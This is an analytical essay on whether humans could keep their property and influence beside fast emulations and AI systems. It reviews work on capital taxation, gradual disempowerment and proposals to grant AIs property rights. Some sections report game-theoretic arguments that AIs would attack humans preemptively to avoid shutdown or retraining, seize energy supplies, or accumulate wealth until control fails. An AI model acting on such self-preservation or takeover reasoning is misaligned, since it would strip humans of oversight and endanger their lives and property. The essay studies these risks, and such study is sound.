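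Votes would give humans more than a warning, but only while humans had enough of them. If one million emulations each had a vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber all biological humans after 13 months. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested giving each family of copies a single vote. With 300 families, humans would outvote the emulations by more than 20 million to one. The emulations would be unlikely to tolerate this for what felt to them like thousands of years.

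A narrow veto seems more promising. Laws that took human property could require the consent of a human assembly, with silence counting as refusal. Slowness would then protect humans, because the emulations could not win by acting before the assembly answered. They could still try to persuade the assembly, and each night they would have most of a subjective year to prepare their case. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 18* warned that less efficient groups would have to defend their resources against political and "memetic" attacks, meaning the spread of persuasive ideas, as well as military ones. The veto would be useless if the emulations' police and judges stopped enforcing it.

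The most drastic safeguard is to become an emulation. A person who did so could run as fast as her managers and read the accounts herself. Most people would remain retirees, because they still couldn't compete for work with copies of the few hundred best workers. But a law that took the savings of emulated retirees would worry every emulation that expected to retire.

Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive the process. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. *Replication Ethics* (2017) cautions that even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the original. Asking the emulation would not settle the matter. A respondent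 in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic.

The new emulation would also face dangers that it never had in a body. Someone who broke into its computer could erase it, or copy it and put the copies to work. And unless lawmakers had prepared for its arrival, the law might not recognise it as anyone at all, a possibility that Gizmodo raises in *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

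A cautious person might keep her body and have an emulated copy of herself look after her money. The copy would know what she wanted better than any hired trustee, and at first it would probably care about her a great deal. After one calendar year, however, a copy running a thousand times faster would have lived for a thousand years. It would remember earning her savings as clearly as she did, and might reasonably think the money was its own.

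## How far the case carries over to fast AI systems

In Hanson's scenario, emulations arrive before any other machine can do most human work. Most of the specialists whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected the opposite order. If they are right, AI systems trained on text and other data would take over paid work first. Much of Hanson's economics would still apply. His 1998 growth model covers any machine that can do a person's job, and his advice to prefer law to values was about "robots" of every kind. The retiree argument is harder to apply to AI systems, because it relies on emulations being people who grow old, live on savings and worry about losing them.

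### Emulations and AI systems compared

| | Emulations in Hanson's scenario | AI systems today | Effect on the case for biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1,000 times human speed in everything they do | Very fast at writing and calculating, slower when they wait for people or equipment | Supervision is just as hard, but centuries of history may not pass |
| Copying | Needs a scan of a suitable person | Needs only a trained model and more hardware | Wages fall at least as far, if AI can do all the work |
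| Motives | Human | Whatever training has produced | Less certain, for better or worse |
| Kinship | They remember human families | They learned from human writing but have no relatives | A weak protection gets weaker |
| Retirement | Most expect to live on savings | They have no savings and no old age | The fear of a bad precedent mostly disappears |
| Property | They earn wages and can own things | Firms own them and keep what they earn | Stronger, while AI systems obey and own nothing |

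Ownership makes the largest immediate difference. Suppose the hardware for an hour's work costs $1 and the customer pays $1.20. An emulation could keep the extra 20 cents, invest it and gradually become an owner. When an AI system does the work, the 20 cents go to the firm's shareholders, or to its customers if rivals force the price down. Humans as a group therefore own everything at the start and, unlike Hanson's retirees, can expect to go on owning it for as long as AI systems can't hold property.

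The arrangement may not last. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first conscious AI system would appear by 2040. Most expected a sizable number of such systems to claim, unprompted, that they have experiences or deserve legal protection or further rights. Respondents thought public support for full civil rights would stay limited for the first decade. They also expected companies to lead in developing conscious systems, which would give the owners a financial interest in the outcome. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who take such minds seriously.

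An AI system without property has nothing to lose if property rules break down. In the repeated game described earlier, a family of emulations spares human owners because it may be weak itself one day. A superseded AI system has no savings to take, and its firm stops running it. Only human shareholders, firms and governments would fear a bad precedent. As long as AI systems do what their owners tell them, the main danger to anyone's property comes from other people, and the historical rates of expropriation apply per calendar year. If the systems stop obeying, the retiree argument offers no reason to expect them to leave human property alone.

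The motives of AI systems are also harder to predict. Emulations would start as copies of people who had mostly kept the law, while an AI system's behaviour depends on its training, which may not cover the situations it later meets. AI systems could still turn out better for humans than emulations would. One that reliably pursued its client's goals would be an ideal trustee, since it would have no clan to enrich and no career to protect. Firms can also start a fresh copy for every task, a precaution that Shulman's superorganisms would have to take deliberately. But a client who hired ten copies of one system to check one another would in effect have one auditor, because the copies would share the same flaws. A few hundred scanned people would differ from one another more than the products of a handful of AI firms do.

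### Fast work without a fast society

If an AI system takes five seconds to write a page that would take a person an hour, it works 720 times as fast, which is not far from the standard speed-up of 1,000. Longer jobs are a better test because they include mistakes and corrections. Suppose a programmer uses AI to port 500,000 lines of code, rewriting them for another language or system, in ten days. A person who ported 500 lines each working day would need about four years, so the AI would finish the job about 150 times as fast.

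Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, though. Porting also suits machines unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. Such a result also wouldn't establish how fast any single system works, since 150 copies working in parallel at human speed could finish in the same time.

The difference between fast work and a fast society matters to human owners. Four years of programming produce a program, but four years in an emulated city would also produce new alliances, changes in the law and workers who had never met the humans whose money they managed. Caplan's calculation depends on these social changes, though AI systems could do a thousand years of work without going through a thousand years of political change. Each copy of a model starts from the same trained state, and many keep no more than a few notes when a task ends. Copies can exchange messages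 and divide up work, so some kind of society is possible, but its members change whenever the firm replaces the model.

The risk may then depend more on the number of new models than on subjective years. Suppose a firm releases four models a year and each has a 0.5% chance of turning against human owners, the figure Caplan used for each generation of emulations. The risk is about 2% per calendar year, compared with 18% for emulations whose generations last 25 subjective years, but it still adds up to about 55% over forty years. This lower estimate would not apply if firms let copies keep their memories for years, trade with one another and pass customs on to their successors.

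Supervising fast AI systems would be as hard as supervising fast emulations, whether or not the systems have a history of their own. The earlier warnings about hidden fees, diluted shares and short deadlines therefore also apply to AI systems, except that another human who controls the system might be behind the fraud.

### The dispute over living on capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) started a dispute in late 2025 about whether people could live on capital beside AI systems. It revived the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, unless governments redistribute heavily or there is a shock such as a war, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulated capital,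 its return fell and wages rose. Machines that can do all human work would change this. Owners could keep adding machines without making them much less profitable, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital.

In the United States, few people own much of the capital that would benefit. As of 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of households' public shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. If 100 adults owned shares in these proportions and lived on a total of $10 million of dividends a year, the richest would get $5.4 million, the next nine about $433,000 each, the next forty $15,000 each, and the poorer fifty $2,000 each. If dividends grew tenfold, the poorer fifty would still get only $20,000 each.

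Many people who own few shares own part of a house, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this would help them much, because an ordinary house adds nothing to the production of computers, robots or energy. They note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Someone who mainly feared rising land rents might do well to trade her house for pasture, but she would then have to live on that land or rent a home elsewhere.

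The gap would then widen. Patient owners would save more, and large investors could buy into young private firms that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine plentiful labour with imported equipment. Patience and returns would have the same effects in Hanson's economy, except that the winners there could include emulations, while here they are all human.

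Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because owners could easily move their investments. At a 5% return, an investor who puts all new investment in a lower-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much there as at home. At a 100% return, this takes at most a year. When Patel shared the essay, he wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

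Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income could fall a long way without reaching zero. It would reach zero only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital grew without limit because its return never fell below what savers demand. He doubts the second condition because the progress that makes machines better also makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite a 30% annual loss of value for graphics processors. At that rate and 5% interest, a $100,000 machine has to earn $35,000 a year to break even. If better models cut its value by 70% in a year, it has to earn $75,000.

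Obsolescence is a practical danger for anyone who lives on income from equipment that loses value quickly. Suppose a retiree owns $100,000 of equipment that loses 30% of its value each year. If she spent everything it earned and replaced none of it, her equipment would be worth less than $3,000 after ten years. Part of the income she spent would therefore have been her original investment.

The two kinds of machine differ on Albrecht's first condition. Cheap emulations could replace people in almost any task, because they are copies of people. AI systems might do nearly everything but leave some work that customers want humans to do, so a collapse in wages is a little less certain. But the income from that work may not be enough to live on. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew tenfold, workers would together earn what they earn now. If the economy only doubled,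 they would earn a fifth as much. Albrecht also warns that taxing capital while people still work would reduce investment and so lower their wages. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth, and more so after full automation than today, but they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider AI systems that act autonomously, and show that taxing them resembles harvesting a renewable resource such as a forest. Taking more this year leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people discount the future. If the systems' capital is worth $100 billion and grows by 40% a year before tax, a yearly tax of 30% of the capital raises $30 billion at first, while a 10% tax raises $10 billion. By the eighth year the lower tax raises more, about $63 billion against $58 billion, and the gap then widens quickly. People with no savings can't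 easily wait eight years, so those who most need the revenue would favour the higher rate, even though it raises less in the long run. Humans could live on such a tax even if they no longer owned the capital, provided they could still collect the tax.

### What a share would still be worth

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks they left the most doubtful premises unstated. In his view, the conclusion also requires that humans survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions beside machines that outthink them, and that everyone keeps respecting private property on any scale. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asks why people treat human property law as if it were among the "inviolable laws of physics". He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd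 that AI could become so capable and still be subject to human control and the property laws of 2025.

If AI systems did the work of managers, judges and police, those systems' instructions would determine what a shareholder's claim was worth. The people who wrote the instructions would then have more power than the shareholders. At an AI firm, they might be a few executives, engineers and officials, who could change the instructions long before the shareholders next met.

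Some people in the dispute still expect shares to count. A plot to take everything would need many participants, any of whom could expose it. If the plotters succeeded, they would have to divide the gains, and they could do so by existing shareholdings, a rule many of them would already consider legitimate. This argument is reasonable if courts and boards keep some of their power during the transition. It is much weaker if they don't, because most of the gains would then go to outside shareholders, and a group strong enough to ignore the courts could do better by dividing everything among its own members.

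Humans might also lose their share of ownership without anyone plotting to take it. The blog post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans with the landed aristocracy at the start of the industrial revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways. They could not buy a little of everything, because much of the growth was in young firms that outsiders could not invest in. The people who built those firms knew far more about them than any landlord did, and kept a large part of the profit. Managers also had more control over each firm than its scattered shareholders did. The post predicts that AI systems will have the same advantages, and concludes that even if only 1% of the value went to newcomers in each round of growth, the old owners' share would eventually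 shrink to almost nothing.

How quickly that happens depends on the size of the leak. Suppose total wealth keeps doubling, humans lose a fixed fraction of what their capital earns, and AI systems keep everything they gain. With a 1% leak, humans would still own 89% of all wealth after 24 doublings, the length of Hanson's two-year era. With a 10% leak they would own 29%, and with a 50% leak only 0.1%. The author thinks that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, so the last figure may be the most relevant. Even then, human wealth would have grown about 17,000-fold, and the author expects people to live much better while their influence declines.

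This argument holds only if AI systems can own the value that leaks to them. As long as they can't, that value goes to other people, such as founders and managers. Most humans then become less important as owners, but humanity as a group loses nothing. Mowshowitz thinks that banning AI systems from owning property would make it very hard for them to do business, but that lifting the ban would let them accumulate all the capital.

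The best reply comes from a commenter under the blog post, who argues that if people learned to make AI systems that reliably served their owners, human investors would have no information disadvantage and no disloyal managers. The aristocrats' position would have been very different if they had owned the same fraction of the industrialists and workers as of the capital, and if all those people had been devoted to enriching them. This would not apply to emulations, who would have interests of their own from the start. Learning to make AI systems reliably serve their owners would therefore make human wealth far safer beside AI systems than beside emulations, but failing to do so could leave humans with even less protection than the retiree argument offers.

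### Institutions that no longer need people

People might keep their legal rights and a comfortable income and still lose control of the institutions that protect both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people find it harder to correct them. These losses reinforce one another. For example, a firm that no longer needs workers can spend more on influencing politics, and a government under its influence may remove rules that slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way.

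"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while controlling less and less of the world. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. Hanson's retirees would be disempowered only in the relative sense, at least while their property lasted.

Taxes show how the process could work. A government that depends on taxing wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from a few AI firms, it would have more reason to please those firms. The English Crown spared the Oxford and Cambridge colleges, which trained its officials, and took the property of the monasteries, whose prayers it no longer valued. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, nearly everyone will gradually lose the protection that the colleges had because they were useful,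 and become as vulnerable as the monasteries were.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also think people could keep some power after their labour lost its value, since the ability to cause damage, for example with engineered viruses, may stay widespread. They hope that people could find a way to share power without devastating the world.

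A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment under their essay that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they threaten a state less as more of it runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have good reason to reduce the danger posed by a large free population. The comment adds that governments now rely on human officials, soldiers and police, and must take account of revolts and elections, but that all these forms of dependence would decline at about the same time as labour's share of income. This seems the stronger side of the exchange, because a threat that would mainly kill other humans is a poor basis for lasting rights.

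*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while it gradually erodes the economic and political systems around it. AI development needs electricity, chip factories and investors, so a general collapse would probably halt it. This is a good objection to scenarios in which society breaks down. It doesn't help much if the power stations and factories keep running but stop serving people, just as the monasteries' fields went on producing grain for new landlords.

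Oil-rich countries are a partial test, because their governments can raise a great deal of revenue without much of their citizens' labour. Many of these countries are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and it saves much of the income in a fund for the whole population. Strong institutions can therefore survive a source of wealth that needs few workers. However, Norway still depends on Norwegians to staff its courts, army and tax offices. In an emulated society, those posts would at least go to minds that remembered being human and might one day need the courts to protect their own savings. AI systems would have neither of these reasons to keep the institutions working for people. Unless their training gave them another, the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be greater with AI systems than with emulations.

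## Whether property rights for AI would protect human property

The retiree argument doesn't carry over well to AI systems, mainly because they own nothing and so would lose nothing if property rules broke down. Two proposals would address this by letting capable AI systems own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, so that AIs gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, would give AIs much the same rights, arguing that AIs with savings would come to rely on the rules that protect everyone's savings.

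### Why both sides might strike first

The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein have in mind AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what others will do, and have goals that partly conflict with their owners'. People can switch off a weaker system, and one that could overpower humanity without risk to itself would not need to bargain.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner gains by deleting or retraining it, and the police and courts would help if it resisted. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to act first. A limited attack would be foolish for either side, because the other could regroup and strike back, so each has reason to make the other permanently powerless. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as attacks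 by humans. They illustrate the conflict with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other side does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and that order depends on the assumption that attacking is better than waiting to defend. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to be deleted.

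A milder reform would forbid owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still let them put it to work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, AIs that obeyed would then get a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500, and neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. This works only if AIs get more than 1,000, so that they prefer obedience to revolt, and humans get more than 3,000, so that they prefer using the AIs to leaving them alone. If humans could gain only 3,999 by exploiting the AIs instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because everything it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share.

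### From one fight to many sales

Trade avoids this problem because both parties gain. For example, an AI that wants computing power for its own purposes might offer a vaccine in return. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a single sale, each party gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both keep the bargain. If one takes the other's goods and gives nothing, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, so without a court neither would risk trading. If a court makes the cheater pay what it owes plus costs, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping the bargain.

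Humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. They could make small contracts, though, and repeat them. At 3 units per sale, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 sales, which is more than a surprise attack would bring. The choice then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
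| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace and war are now both stable. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which yields 1,000, than by continuing to trade, which yields nothing. When trade is worth 6,000 to each side, it is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. When trade is worth 10,000, anything more than a one in six chance is enough. So the rights help only if each side already has some confidence that the other will trade.

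The total for 1,667 sales also leaves out impatience, which makes later sales count for less. More sales can make up for this only if the impatience is mild, though Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just mean more sales. If each sale counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For the series to be worth 5,000, each sale can count for at most 0.06% less than the one before, or about 20% less per year at one sale a day.

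Most people are more patient than that, but a fast AI might not be. Suppose it ran 1,000 times faster than its human customers and discounted the future by 3% per subjective year. Each day's sale would count for about 8% less than the previous day's, and an endless series of daily sales would be worth about 38 units. Nobody knows whether AIs would be this impatient. If they were, trade at human speed would give them little reason to keep the peace.

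Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment arguably supports Assadi's proposal more than Salib and Goldstein's, because the participants gained a stake in a shared market without hiring each other.

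### What humans would have to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while AIs want something that humans have. Salib and Goldstein accept that human labour must stay valuable to AIs for the protection to last. Humans could also sell land, computers and other resources that AIs would put to better use, and a war would destroy some of these. But once AIs had bought what they wanted, they would no longer have this reason to keep the peace.

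People may stay better than machines at some jobs for longer than many expect, especially jobs that need dexterity. Even if AIs became better at everything, they could still gain by hiring people, because of comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable.

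How well property rights for AI would protect human property depends a lot on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. If energy were the limit, and a robot could maintain the servers with less of it than a technician needs to stay alive, hiring the technician would waste energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case AIs would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage, especially if machines drive up the cost of land and energy.

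In *ai rights for human safety*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein's side replied that this depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. They also mentioned cost disease, the tendency of slow, labour-intensive services to take a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper. Manufacturing, for example, shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because it became so productive. Cost disease could keep human workers' incomes up, but it would do little for people who can't work.

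### Sparing the obsolete

Assadi drops the assumption about labour and imagines AIs doing all the work while humans live on land, shares and bonds. He would give rights only to AIs whose goals persist from one task to the next, which he thinks rules out systems like Claude Opus 4.5. AIs with these rights could refuse work, demand wages and invest their earnings. Humans could not own these AIs but could own anything else, including the firms that make them.

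To explain why the AIs would leave these owners alone, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. Seizing it would be illegal, but 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks other Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the answer, but the main reason is that owners everywhere would fear they were next, and people would work and invest less if they expected to lose the proceeds.

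The figures for Alaska support him. $1 trillion shared among some 340 million other Americans is about $3,000 each. Americans own very roughly $170 trillion in total, so a fall of 0.6% in the value of everything else would cancel the gain. But Alaska is an easy case because it is small. When AIs first receive property rights, humans will own almost everything. If AIs held 1% of all wealth and seized the rest, they would be ten times richer than before even if the upheaval destroyed nine tenths of the total.

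Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on a real case of the damage Assadi has in mind. The Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreigners who had lent to these merchants couldn't get their money back, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. This is better evidence for Assadi than the collapse in Russia after 1917, because the Inquisition picked out one group of owners and still harmed the credit of others. However, this didn't stop the Inquisition, which kept what it seized while others bore most of the harm.

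Only AIs that expect to become weak would fear that their property will be seized next. In the AXRP interview, Assadi imagines three types of AI: A systems are the least capable, B systems are better, and C systems are the best. Suppose that humans have become useless and the AIs seize their property. The A systems still have jobs, but they can see that better systems will replace them too, leaving them with only their savings, as the humans were. Obsolescence plays the same role here as old age does in the retiree argument.

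Daniel Filan objected that useful AIs could agree to rob the useless. Assadi answered that the useful AIs might fear becoming obsolete and being robbed in turn. Filan replied that AI progress might eventually end, leaving the best systems with nothing to fear. Assadi thought systems could still become obsolete, because fashions and ways of organising companies keep changing, and a system that suits one may not suit the next.

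He also argued that the best AIs might not rob humans even if they were in no danger of being robbed themselves. Filan described an economy in which the best AIs did 60% of the work and lesser systems did 40%. If the best AIs robbed humans, the lesser ones might strike or demand higher pay for fear of being robbed next. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could instead destroy the lesser ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the lesser systems could wreck the computers first, and that small systems would still be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive jobs, so somebody would have to build them again.

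The argument works only if obsolete AIs still have savings and still want them. Filan noted that anyone who builds an AI to work would prefer one with no wish to retire. A developer might also train its systems to hand over all their wages and accept replacement calmly. Those systems would have no savings to protect, so they would have no reason to take it as a warning if humans lost theirs.

### Upgrades, better coordination and partial seizures

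An AI may never become obsolete if its owner, or the AI itself, can keep improving it. Filan thinks this would be easier than improving people, because engineers can design AIs for upgrading and keep full records of how they trained them. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be continuously upgraded too. That might help people willing to change a great deal to keep working, but it does not help the people his argument was supposed to protect, who want to stay as they are and live on their investments.

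Filan also raised the possibility that AIs will be so much better than humans at working together that they leave us out of their system of property, as we leave out animals. Assadi replied that we don't trade with ants because they can't understand an offer, and that if they could, we would gladly pay them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs, he said, can make us offers that we understand. He compared humans to a man who sells ice cream on the beach and keeps his cart, which Amazon doesn't take even though he could never follow its legal and computer systems.

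The comparison between the ice cream seller and Amazon is reassuring only because both are subject to the same police and courts, and human voters would be angry if Amazon robbed him. A better reason to doubt that AIs would act as one is that they would still have trouble trusting one another. Assadi notes that even perfectly rational parties hide their strengths and can't always commit to keeping a promise. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce an agreement, but one party could secretly give it a flaw. Each advance in cooperation would probably also leave some AIs behind, giving them reason to fear exclusion too.

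Filan's sharper example was that people eat pigs, even though more capable AIs may one day decide how to treat people. If fear of setting a bad precedent were a strong motive, those who worry most about AI should refuse to eat meat, but Filan says most of them don't. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this connection, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He added that animals don't respect one another's lives, so eating them breaks no shared rule. He admitted that the argument might be a reason for him to become vegetarian again. The example is good evidence that a distant, uncertain precedent has little influence on behaviour, at least among humans.

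Assadi's argument is weakest against partial seizures. Taking a tenth of human wealth through a special tax would frighten other owners much less than taking all of it. Assadi agreed that such seizures can be economically rational, and gave the example of President Thomas Jefferson's policy of pressing Native Americans to give up most of their land in half-forced sales. He expects AIs to control most property whatever happens, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings, and he thinks they would then have little reason to fight over the rest. But he also expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose their property in them.

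Filan added that one seizure could make the next more likely. If each of many AIs had a 0.5% chance of starting one, some AI would probably do so eventually, and others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", but suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system.

When asked, Assadi put the chance of human extinction, slavery or something similar at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs receive property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains even with property rights comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. It would have nobody left to trade with or fear, so property rights would be useless against it. In his essay, he puts the chance of such a rapid takeoff, driven by AI that improves its own software, at 5% to 10%. These are personal guesses,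 and they understate the risk to property owners because they leave out every outcome in which people survive but lose much of what they have.

### How rights could make AI more dangerous

An AI can use property rights to become stronger. It could sell its work, buy computers with the proceeds, run more copies of itself and earn still more. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. They would own half of all wealth within 22 years. At some point they might have their own power stations, chip factories and robots, and no longer need to buy anything from humans.

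Salib and Goldstein's model does not capture this danger, because an attack in it is always worth 5,000 in total, however rich the two sides have become through trade. In reality an attacker would keep what it had already earned and could also take the other side's savings, which would grow as peaceful trade continued. If humans saved 3 units from each of 10,000 sales, they would hold 30,000. An AI that could safely seize half of this would gain as much at once as it would from 5,000 more sales.

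Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that AIs will use contracts to empower themselves. They answer that the incentives to cooperate are strong enough that, if the rights have any effect, the expected effect is beneficial. As a precaution, they would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. But these limits would be hard to enforce against a rich AI. In their own example of a good bargain, an AI receives computing power in exchange for a vaccine, and it can use that computing power to run copies or train a better version of itself. It could also pay people to do whatever the law forbade it to do.

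Growing AI wealth could also tempt humans to attack the AIs, because a side that is strong now but expects to be weaker later has a reason to strike early. Salib and Goldstein mention this problem, known as the Thucydides trap. They think that rights which benefit both sides avoid it. Trade would make waiting more attractive to humans, but it would also make the AIs stronger in the meantime.

Withholding rights is risky too. Assadi argues that AIs without any would have an obvious common cause against humans, and that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. Salib and Goldstein add that courts can fine an AI only if it has money. Both points apply to AIs whose goals humans have failed to control. If people could make AIs reliably obedient, the AIs would have no reason to revolt, and giving them property would needlessly create a rival class of owners. The case for rights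 therefore depends on humans failing to control the AIs' goals but still controlling how fast the AIs grow. This is possible, but AIs with uncontrolled goals would be harder to keep from growing too fast.

It is also unclear who would pay to build AIs that keep their own wages. Assadi recalled that Filan, interviewing Salib for AXRP's *44* (2025), had asked whether the idea was secretly a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi suggested that firms could train AIs to pay them voluntarily, or hold a stake in each AI's earnings. He thought this would encourage firms to make AIs that share human goals, since an AI with other goals would keep its money. Filan objected that a firm able to train an AI to give up its wages could presumably train it to do anything else, so property rights would add nothing to human safety. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to train, but later ones could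 drift away from human goals, and by then people would need the protection of property rights.

### An owner who cannot work

If a woman of seventy owns $300,000 of shares and can't work, the two proposals would protect her in different ways and at different times.

| | AIs remain property | Salib and Goldstein | Assadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why AIs would leave her shares alone | They obey their owners | They want to go on trading with people | They fear losing their own savings later |
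| Does it matter that she can't work? | No | Yes, unless human workers protect her | No |
| What would end the protection | AIs stop obeying | AIs no longer need human labour or resources | AIs stop fearing obsolescence, or one AI outgrows the rest |
| Who receives what AIs earn | The firms that own them | The AIs, at least in part | The AIs, except what they pay or owe to the firms |

Salib and Goldstein's model treats humanity as a single player, so it can't explain why AIs would spare people who have nothing left to sell them. AIs could rob pensioners while still trading with the technicians who maintain their servers. The technicians might refuse to work for AIs that had robbed their parents, or because they feared being robbed in old age themselves. That would protect pensioners in much the way they are protected today, but only until AIs could maintain their own servers.

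Assadi's argument addresses the human retiree's situation, but it would take time to apply, because AIs have to build up savings and watch other AIs become obsolete before they have much reason to defend idle owners. He expects AIs to be better than people at some jobs and worse at others for a long period, and during that period their need for human workers could restrain them. The two arguments therefore complement each other fairly well if human labour keeps its value until AIs have substantial savings. If machines took over the last human jobs while people still owned nearly everything, the retiree would have neither protection when robbing her was most profitable.

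Her income would also change. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AIs would help make better economic outcomes possible. It suggests that growth could make people in 2025 look as poor to people in 2100 as people in 1800 looked to people in 1975. She would share in this growth only through what she owns. Suppose AI firms now kept all the profits from their systems, and the new law left them a 10% stake. Their shareholders would then get a tenth as much from the same work. Shares in AI developers would fall accordingly, while land, power stations and chip factories would keep their value better because the AIs would have to pay to use them.
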